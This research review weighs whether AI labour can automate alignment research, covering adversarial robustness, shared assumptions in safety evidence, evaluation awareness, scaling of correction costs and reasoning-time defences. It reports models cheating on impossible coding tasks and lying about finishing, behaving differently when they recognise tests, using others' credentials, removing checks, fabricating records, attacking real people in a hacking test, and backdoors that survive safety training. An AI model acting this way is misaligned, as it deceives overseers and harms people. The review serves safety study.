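Researchers in adversarial robustness, who study how to stop people from fooling a model on purpose, have run plenty of experiments and had a clear measure of success. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, described the field's record to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). About ten years earlier, researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give almost any answer. In Carlini's example, a model correctly identified a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that no person would notice, it classified the cat as guacamole with 99% confidence.

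Attackers find these changes with gradient descent, the method developers use to train models, but they change the image to increase the model's error instead of changing the weights to reduce it. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it automatically. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a proposed defence worked. Testers of ordinary software have no comparable way to find all its bugs.

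Researchers still published defences that did not work. Carlini demonstrated this with one from a leading computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy rose to nearly 100% under the paper's own attack, which should have lowered it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The best work had stalled too. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the best accuracy under attack rose steadily up to 2020. If that trend had continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off for four years. The field had by then produced more than 9,000 papers on a problem that, as Carlini put it, any five-year-old can solve. In a set of slides, Carlini (2022) compared this with cryptography, where six years of work had led to AES, a cipher he called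 basically perfect.

This counts against the compute position, because the task had a trustworthy score and an automatic attack, yet a decade of effort and more trials did not solve it.

Carlini did acknowledge some progress, though. He told Cognitive Revolution, in *The Adversarial Mind*, that a model trained against a particular kind of attack usually keeps 50% to 70% accuracy under that attack, which is far better than nothing. He also thought the field might have chosen too hard a problem, since it assumed an attacker who can see the whole model and alter any pixel. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving this one.

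Whether they can follow that advice depends on what they are worried about. People who want to misuse a model search for the weakest point in its safeguards, and a scheming model might too, but a model that makes random mistakes in ordinary use does not. Carlini defended the adversarial standard by arguing that if a determined attacker can't make something happen, chance won't either. But chance won't necessarily cause every failure that an attacker can, so a defence that fails his test may still be useful.

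Since the talk, researchers have mostly moved from images to language models, where the problem is harder. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, lists what changed. With images, researchers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. With language models, an attacker can write anything, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Human attackers also still did better than automated ones, so defenders could no longer use automated attacks to find the worst case.

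Researchers often have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues pointed out that a defence that uses the same judge internally, and blocks whatever it flags, gets a perfect score by definition, even if the judge is easy to fool. This is a small example of the argument from missing theory, because researchers can raise the score as far as they like without learning whether the model is safe.

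Later work has not been much more encouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. Scholten, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) attributed the field's slow progress partly to a focus on improving target metrics without rigorous, standardised evaluation. Rando and colleagues gave the 2026 version of their paper a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Some defences have measurably improved, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes existing ones as reactive, built for known classes of attack. It argues that a defence can't generalise to new attacks unless its designers understand what causes the vulnerability.

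The history of the field is good evidence that experiments and a clear score can be insufficient, but weak evidence that a theory would have been enough. For images, researchers did have some theory. They could build certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a given size, but the problem remains largely unsolved.

### What the theorists are looking for

MIRI spent years looking for a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute failed to find one.

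This is difficult for an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected value. If it expects more value from running than from being switched off, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it expects more value from being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. A designer could try to make the two values exactly equal, but then the agent has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new system it builds. Running a larger agent of this kind does not help, because it would follow the same incentives more effectively.

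The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is trying to define mathematically what makes a good explanation of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testers who try inputs at random would need about a billion attempts, on average, to see it once, and ten times as many if the failure were ten times rarer. With a good enough explanation of how the model works, they might estimate the risk without waiting for a failure.

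*The Sweet Lesson* quotes a description of ARC's plan, in which a formula would score explanations by how much of the important behaviour they account for. An algorithm with a fixed compute budget would then build an explanation piece by piece. Most of the search would rely on compute, but theorists would first need to find a suitable formula for the algorithm to optimise. Hoogland also listed as an open question whether such an algorithm would find the most informative pieces first or whether its own biases would interfere.

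Hoogland also replied to those who think theory must start from nothing. Earlier theorists didn't know what advanced AI would look like, so they listed desirable properties and asked what ideal reasoner or agent would have them. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which studies ideal agents through the mathematics of learning, is in this tradition. Now that researchers roughly know what kinds of systems advanced AI might consist of, they can also study where actual training methods lead as compute increases. Hoogland thought the field probably needs both approaches.

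Researchers were less sure what form advanced AI would take when they were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four did not. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He thought general AI might differ from language models as much as they differ from AlphaGo. Two of the seven wanted to focus on language models regardless of how likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on a system from a future paradigm.

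The need for new ideas also doesn't mean that people must come up with all of them. AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so theorists who can state precisely what result they need may get it quickly. Neither MIRI's problem nor ARC's is fully stated in this way, since much of the work is finding the right definition. A comment under *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) lists ARC's theory among the problems that are difficult to speed up with AI now but might become easy to speed up after a few years of hard work. On that view, theorists should work now on stating their problems precisely, so that they can use compute to solve them later.

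### Work that can't be divided

Some projects take a long time however many people work on them. If a theory needs 20 steps, each step depends on the one before, and each takes six months, the theory will take ten years. Extra workers can explore side questions, but they can't start on step 12 until someone finishes step 11.

Most projects combine work that can be divided among many workers with work that has to happen in order. The sequential part limits the gain from adding workers, as the work left to people does in Leike's plan. If the sequential part's share of the work is s and N workers divide up the rest, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. If s is 20%, ten workers are about 3.6 times as fast as one, and ten thousand are not quite 5 times as fast.

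Yudkowsky added that extra workers may do harm in a field where people can't recognise good work. He thought a billion dollars for AI safety would produce mostly noise, which would drown out the little progress there was. He also didn't expect much from paying famous scientists $5 million each to switch fields, because many of them had proved their ability where results quickly show who is right, and might not do as well without that feedback. He had somewhat more hope for a credible promise of large rewards for good work once it was done.

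*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models of research progress. In the additive model, total progress is human research plus AI research. In the multiplicative model, people mainly direct and judge the AI's work, so progress is the product of the two. Suppose AI contributes 1,000 units and people double their contribution from 10 to 20. Total progress rises by about 1% in the additive model, from 1,010 to 1,020, but doubles in the multiplicative one. If the multiplicative model is closer to the truth, a deeper understanding gained today will be worth far more once AI labour is plentiful.

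A critic can deny that the chain of dependent steps is long, or that each step takes a fixed time. The second objection looks stronger, because an AI researcher can think faster than a person and work around the clock. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, David Krueger said that the small number of decisions people can make in a day severely limits AI research, and that people sped up a millionfold could improve their designs just by thinking harder. Compute can speed up a chain of thinking, but it helps less if each step has to wait for a long training run or for people to understand the last result.

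One commenter also doubted that people's ability to supervise research would limit it for long. He preferred work on oversight because he thought it would let people safely use stronger AI on every problem. The two models' author replied that, without the scientific progress that is missing, nobody can say how much risk such oversight removes.

Nobody can yet quantify s for alignment, so the argument is mainly a reason not to assume that a thousand times more researchers, human or artificial, will produce a thousand times more progress.

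### Progress by accumulation

This argument may be wrong about how fields advance, because many fields have no single hard problem at their centre. In AI capability research, for example, researchers can improve data, network designs, training algorithms, code and chips largely independently, and the gains multiply. Ten separate improvements of 20% make a system about six times better. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess have also made much of their progress in small steps. If safety research is similar, compute is useful because it lets researchers take more of these steps.

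People who think ideas must come first reply that those fields had already solved their central problems. Deep learning works, so capability researchers can focus on improving its parts. They also warn that a new paradigm can make earlier work obsolete, as happened to much research on computer vision and language when deep learning arrived.

But many people in AI failed to notice when deep learning had solved the central problem, and some may still not accept it. Alignment researchers could now have a basic approach that is good enough without realizing it, and need only to improve it patiently. A field can also face a series of obstacles that look fundamental at the time. Robotics engineers struggled in turn with gearboxes, motors and processor speed, and each became routine once it was good enough.

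But small steps add up only if the earlier ones keep working. A better gearbox still works after someone improves the motor. In adversarial robustness, attackers kept breaking the defences proposed in earlier papers, so thousands of papers added up to little. Alignment methods are like the gearbox as long as models make honest mistakes, but if models start working against the methods, the methods will be more like those broken defences.

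Both sides mostly agree that AI will change a great deal before it becomes vastly superhuman. Those who share Leike's hopes would leave the next paradigm to AI systems that do research. The other side answers that people can't safely hand over the work unless they understand enough to tell whether its results will still hold after the change.

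## The case that checking and institutions are the limit

Before people can hand alignment research over to AI systems, they have to be able to tell which results to believe. Some researchers think this ability is scarcer than compute or ideas. If a company ran a million AI researchers and one of them wrote down the right theory, people might still be unable to tell it from the plausible wrong ones. Others think the limit is the organisations that have to carry out the research and act on it.

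### Why some research is harder to check

Carlsmith thinks people are worse at evaluating normal science than "number-go-up" research, and worse still at evaluating conceptual research. The questions in normal science are fuzzier than whether a number improved, but he thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them because scientists can test hypotheses by experiment and check the mathematics.

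Fields that lack one of these usually have more trouble. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle debates about ideas that make no testable predictions. Conceptual researchers have neither experiments nor proofs, so they can't check their answers directly. Carlsmith counts parts of alignment as conceptual research, including threat models, overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use.

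People can also judge a piece of work by where it came from. In Carlsmith's example, someone reading a string theory textbook can check the contents, or can trust the book because professors of string theory wrote it. Alignment researchers do both with their colleagues' papers, since they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to think this of an AI system. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes systems that seemed to barely try on tasks that were very hard to check, especially conceptual ones.

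So reviewers have to rely more on the work itself, and dividing it into small pieces may not help enough. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory research this way, even if they listened to AI systems debate it.

A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work, because experimenters must work out what they are really measuring. Carlsmith replied that much alignment research still seems comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating research. His reply is convincing as long as later experiments expose mistaken concepts, but in alignment they might not do so in time.

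### What a safety assessment has to deliver

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a research programme could fail while everyone involved thinks it has succeeded. In the optimists' favour, they assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because people would then know they had failed.

The programme's final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated. If a calibrated assessor gives each of 1,000 systems a 1% risk of scheming, about ten will be schemers. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but developers will have only a few generations of AI systems to check against, and one bad miss could be catastrophic. If Agent N+1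 will do alignment research, the assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess Agent N+2.

All the evidence for this estimate comes from proxies, a limit that OpenAI also acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*. Someone has to judge what the results imply for a stronger model.

Scientists have often made such judgements badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on doing the same, since they may learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after a misaligned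 system is in use.

Assessors also have to combine the evidence. They can get this wrong even if every single paper is correct about its own uncertainty.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Treated as independent, the papers make scheming look very unlikely, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

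Ten papers offer much less protection against error if they all rest on the same assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that one sound paper would be enough to show that Agent N+1 is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If the only possible flaw is a shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%, a billion times higher. A reviewer who looked at only one paper would estimate a 10% chance of error in both cases.

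Even slight dependence between the papers makes them much more likely to all fail together. If the shared assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, and unrelated flaws account for the rest of each paper's 10% chance of failure, all ten papers fail together about 1% of the time. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would not bring that figure below 1%.

Dependence between papers can sometimes help, though. Suppose a safety case needs all ten papers to be right, and each has a 90% chance of being right. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%, but if they are either all right or all wrong, it is 90%. Assessors become overconfident when they treat papers that share a weakness as separate backups.

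Some shared weaknesses are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique for reading a model's internal state. Bowkis and colleagues point out a less obvious kind, where a group of papers is dependent even though no two of them are. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

An agent could pick a few key papers for people to study, leaving fewer connections to work out, but people would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers in other industries map dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. These might help, but they can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

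### Why reviewers might miss more errors

Human researchers also make hidden mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research would be harder to spot.

Optimisation pressure can make an agent's errors harder to catch. Suppose reviewers can recognise nine out of ten kinds of error. Training an agent on their approval may remove most of those nine and leave the tenth. The agent's work then contains fewer errors, but reviewers catch almost none of those that remain. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, described something similar in a November 2026 lecture series. According to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

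Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, which leaves more room for hidden connections and puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Finally, a solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb drawn from enormous amounts of data.

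Models already produce false successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these cases, so they aren't evidence that reviewers would miss them. The five reasons are mostly predictions, though one experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would test them more directly. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find the errors with the help of agents.

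Errors could spread further once agents also choose the measurements. People invented PGR, and agents then tried to raise it. If an agent invents a flawed metric that reviewers accept, all research that optimises for it will inherit the flaw.

### Feedback that is unsafe to get

Capability researchers also face fuzzy tasks and plausible-looking mistakes. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, Griffin (2026) argues that they differ from alignment researchers in how safely they can find out what works.

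Researchers often have to choose between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish puts no patient at risk, but a drug that works on cells may not work in people. Giving the drug to a patient is much more informative, but does much more harm if the drug fails.

A company that wants an AI system to make money can move between these extremes gradually. It can train the system to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then a whole company by any legal means. Each step is closer to what the company wants but carries more financial and legal risk. If an attempt loses money, the company can learn from it before the next. Even vague tasks eventually get a score. It's hard to say whether a research idea is good, for example, but the resulting models will do better or worse on benchmarks.

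Alignment researchers may have no such series of steps. The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to release it and see whether a catastrophe follows. A safe substitute is to have reviewers judge the research, but this rewards research for looking good. Griffin claims only that capability researchers can usually get their feedback without disaster, and their work may well still produce a dangerous system. If this difference in feedback persists while AI systems improve themselves, automated alignment research could fall behind even if alignment is solvable in principle.

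Carlsmith finds some comfort in the comparison with other fields. Companies want AI systems to design products, plan strategy and look for cures for cancer, so they will need ways to check that work, and those methods could carry over to alignment. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the methods may come too late if AI speeds up capability research well before it speeds up science in general.

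The problem is less serious if progress is continuous, because each model's behaviour in real use is then evidence about its successor. A commenter on Griffin's note thought progress had been continuous. The same commenter thought that people, too, find alignment difficult without a measurable goal, which would make the missing feedback a problem for the whole field and not just for automation.

A security incident in July 2026 provided this intermediate kind of feedback. During a test of its hacking ability at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly,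 it said that attacking would harm real people. So evaluators can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators worry more often about the opposite case, in which a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

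That figure counts episodes in which the question came up, whether or not it changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that is closer to the effect on behavior. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little in Anthropic's report about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

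Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites earlier tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reported. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

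Experiments have given mixed results on how models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the instructions for a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

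OpenAI found the reverse when it compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. They respected the warnings in 61% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

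Leike's evidence from Claude Opus 4.5 is the best reason to think that models' recognition of tests can be a minor problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that after Anthropic removed the dataset that had caused much of the model's awareness of tests, the model was much less aware of them and also much less misaligned. If its good scores had come mainly from spotting tests, removing the dataset should have made them worse.

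But this was one model from November 2025, and its successors are better at recognising tests. OpenAI warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Anthropic's automated researchers face a related problem. Chen and colleagues note that people have to adapt benchmarks to each model as the tasks become too easy. Evaluators therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests, since a test that works on one model may not work on the next.

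### Institutional capacity

Even a reliable test helps little if nobody has the time to run it or the authority to act on the result. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, objects to what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research. In that version, a lack of AI capability holds alignment research back, so the research will speed up as more capable systems bring greater risks. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that the main obstacles are instead structural, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

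Carlsmith describes practical failures that fit this claim. A company could have a trustworthy AI researcher as good as the best human experts and still give it too little time, compute, staff or attention from its leaders. The company might also never build such a researcher, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to give feedback, and training an AI system for a specific kind of research takes a lot of tedious engineering. Carlsmith considers these problems extremely serious and has no clever answer to them beyond making time for the work and doing it.

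Decision-makers may also be unable to follow the case for a system's safety. A commenter on Griffin's note compared company heads and government officials to the US Army officers who had to take physicists' word that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Different experts could each check one part, such as the mathematics or the engineering, but the commenter would not trust that with the world at stake. As the example of the ten papers shows, every part can pass its check while all the experts miss an assumption that the parts share.

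An institution that can stop, such as a company able to delay a release for a year, has less need of an early answer. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. But an institution that stops still has to decide when to start again, and for that it needs an assessment it can trust. The capacity to stop can give institutions more time for checking, so the two shortages are connected, but stopping and checking can't fully replace each other.

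### Whether compute or ideas can improve checking

Leike responds to the worry about checking by arguing that researchers keep making alignment easier to measure. Besides PGR and automated auditing, he mentions automated red-teaming, in which AI systems attack the safeguards meant to contain a model. The examples are real, but Bowkis and colleagues would say that each is another proxy. The two sides disagree about whether a growing collection of proxies comes close enough to what researchers care about.

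Leike also expects people to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is their own field. Carlsmith adds that human review need not slow the research down, since agents could keep working while people check what they have done and step in only when they find a problem. The similarity between agents would even help, since correcting the model they all run on would fix the same mistake everywhere. This works only for mistakes that people can recognise, so it doesn't help with those they would also make themselves, or with research well above the human level.

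Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. He thinks it mainly takes much more of the empirical work that researchers already do. Once AI systems can do that kind of work as well as top experts, they could run many experiments on scalable oversight and on tools for reading a model's internal state, which would improve people's ability to judge conceptual research. If he is right, more compute can improve checking, provided that people start with the research they can already check.

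Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to run such experiments on tasks with known answers. Non-experts could use AI assistance to judge work that experts can grade. Agents could also try to reproduce research finished after their training data ends. To make the evidence easier to combine, an agent could replace a large body of papers with a few new ones. These would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. A commenter on their paper proposed tools that point out shared assumptions and datasets, and "falsifier" agents that work alongside the main researcher.

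OpenAI already uses compute for some of this checking. It gives auditing agents a considerable amount to search for misbehaviour, and they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data. These findings are useful because people could then confirm them. A wrong judgement about what an experiment implies for a future model doesn't leave similar evidence for people to check.

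For such judgements, better checking may need a new idea. A commenter on *Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* points out that any measuring device automates observations that people used to make, but that someone first has to understand that part of the research well. The commenter imagines a "thermometer" that copies a person who sticks a finger into something and says how hot it feels. An AI judge trained to predict reviewers' approval would be this kind of thermometer.

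One example is the unsolved problem of combining evidence. A debate comes down to one step that the judge can check, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain estimates that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle this well. More compute would let the agents debate each estimate for longer, but the judge still wouldn't know how to combine the estimates.

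## Whether safety methods improve with compute as fast as models grow

Hoogland asked for safety methods that improve with compute, but how fast they improve also matters, because developers use the same compute to build larger models. People can't yet combine all the evidence about a model's safety into one estimate, but they can measure what it costs to correct a single known fault and repeat the measurement on larger models. Scaling makes the fault easier to deal with if this cost grows more slowly than the developer's safety budget, and harder with every generation if it grows faster.

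### The exponent and the budget

Canale proposed a formula for this in October 2026. For each kind of risk, the alignment burden is

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the model's size or some other stand-in for its capability. The constant a sets how expensive the correction is to begin with, and the exponent α sets how quickly the cost grows.

If a developer always spends the same share of its compute on safety, as Barak wants, and its total compute grows in proportion to N, then its safety budget also grows in proportion to N. The burden grows as N^α, so the fraction of the budget it takes up is proportional to N^(α−1). This fraction shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1.

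The table shows the burden relative to the budget, starting at 1, when each generation of models is ten times as large as the last.

| α | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.82 |

A correction that takes 5% of the safety budget today would take about 0.3% after three generations if α is 0.6, and about 14% if α is 1.15. The correction would need more compute in both cases. Even if α is 0.6, it would need 63 times as much for a model a thousand times larger.

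The threshold also depends on how fast the developer chooses to grow its safety budget. If the budget grew only with the square root of N, the threshold would be 0.5, and a burden with an α of 0.6 would outgrow the budget. Because α describes one method applied to one risk and judged by one test, a better method can change it.

### What Canale measured

In his or her first study, Canale reused other researchers' published records of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. The models were text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the main task was detecting spam. Canale counted the compute each classifier needed before attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. The smallest classifier needed about 0.3% of its pretraining compute, and the largest about 0.03%.

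In the second study, the pilot on Qwen2.5, Canale left each model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct the model. For most risks, he tested the correction on questions with two possible answers, and he counted it only if the model kept its general knowledge.

| Fault | Target | α | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | Succeed at most 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Below 1 |
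| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Below 1 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Below 1 |
| Sycophancy | Matches the user's view at most 55% of the time | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Fires at most 10% of the time | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Fires at most 10% of the time | None | None | Survived at four of five sizes |

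The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because Canale tested several risks at once.

An exponent near zero means that correcting false answers took about the same compute at every model size. Each training example takes more compute on a larger model, but the larger models needed correspondingly fewer examples.

Sycophancy shows that a fault can become more common as models grow without becoming harder to correct. Before correction, the share of answers that matched the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not clearly rise with size. Canale later added two more training runs on the largest model, which lowered the estimated exponent to 0.83 but didn't settle whether it is below 1.

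The backdoor, by contrast, usually survived 4,096 examples of safety training when the training data didn't contain the trigger. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, it still fired on most prompts that contained the trigger. Canale had put the backdoor in a separate frozen add-on, which the safety training could counteract but not edit, so backdoors may be less persistent in other setups.

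The other exponents all apply only when a developer already knows what to correct. The spam figure includes the compute spent searching for successful attacks, but the pilot's exponents count only training, not the search for faults or the testing. Testing took between 45% and 71% of the chip time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. If finding and confirming faults gets harder as models grow, the total compute needed for safety could grow faster than any exponent in the table indicates, as people who think checking is the main limit expect.

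These results come from one independent author, Canale, who tested open models and makes no claim about the leading commercial systems. The result for false answers also depends on how the target is set. Larger models started much closer to the target, because the rate of false answers before safety training fell from 53% to 12% as model size increased. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.

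Repeating the experiments on Qwen3, a second family of open models, again gave exponents below 1 for false answers and dispositions, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. In the spam experiment, the smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training, which probably inflated their compute use and made the exponent look lower. When trained on a weaker kind of attack, no classifier of any size reached the target, so that method has no exponent.

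### Why small models can understate later costs

A developer has to correct many faults, and the compute needed to correct each one may grow at a different rate. The fault whose compute needs grow fastest can take up a small part of the total at first and still take up most of it later.

In a hypothetical small model with two faults, correcting the first takes 9 units of resources and has an α of 0.6, while correcting the second takes 1 unit and has an α of 1.15. Measuring only the total on small models would give an exponent of about 0.655, which predicts that a model a thousand times larger would need about 920 units. It would actually need about 3,390, more than 80% of them for the second fault. By then the total would be growing faster than the model, although the early measurements had suggested it would grow more slowly.

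Canale proved that this happens whenever the total is a sum of such power laws with different exponents. A fit on small models then always underestimates the total for larger ones. The error gets worse if undetected faults grow at least as fast as known ones.

The pilot shows signs of this. The exponent for risky dispositions is 0.48 across all model sizes, but 0.71 if the fit starts at 3 billion parameters. A curved fit puts it at about 0.99 for the largest model, with a wide margin of error. Most of the advantage of scale therefore came from the smaller models, and at the top of the range the amount of correction needed may already have been growing as fast as the budget. Canale had not planned the last two fits, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

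The theorem does not cover faults that disappear as models grow, and in those cases small models can look worse than large ones will be. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a sharp change at a critical model size. In the model families it covers, better reasoning came with worse truthfulness below that size and with better truthfulness above it. A trend fitted only to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that truthfulness would keep falling as reasoning improved.

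### Longer reasoning

Developers can also spend compute while a model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model when someone is trying to make it break a rule. They let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for different lengths of time and did not train them against the attacks.

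Longer reasoning helped most where the rule was unambiguous, as in a mathematics problem with one right answer. The attacker's success rate at a given level of effort often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning has an advantage over most defences because it also improves ordinary performance, which other defences often make worse.

The group also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to violate content policies. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. But they needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement wasn't steady.

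Longer reasoning brought small gains or none where the rule was ambiguous. Some requests were for information with both harmful and harmless uses, and even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but needs somebody else to write the law and close its loopholes. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, longer reasoning helped with crisp tasks but did little for fuzzy ones.

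In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping secrets. Longer reasoning hardly changed how the models handled openly harmful requests.

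When they checked the reasoning itself, the result reversed. Longer reasoning was more likely to contain the secret or the unwanted content, even when the final answer did not. By this measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer.

If each token has a small independent chance p of revealing something, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is one in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

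Many companies hide a model's reasoning from users, which removes the most direct danger. But Wu and colleagues pointed out that a model may call outside tools while it reasons, so a bad step can have consequences before there is a final answer to check.

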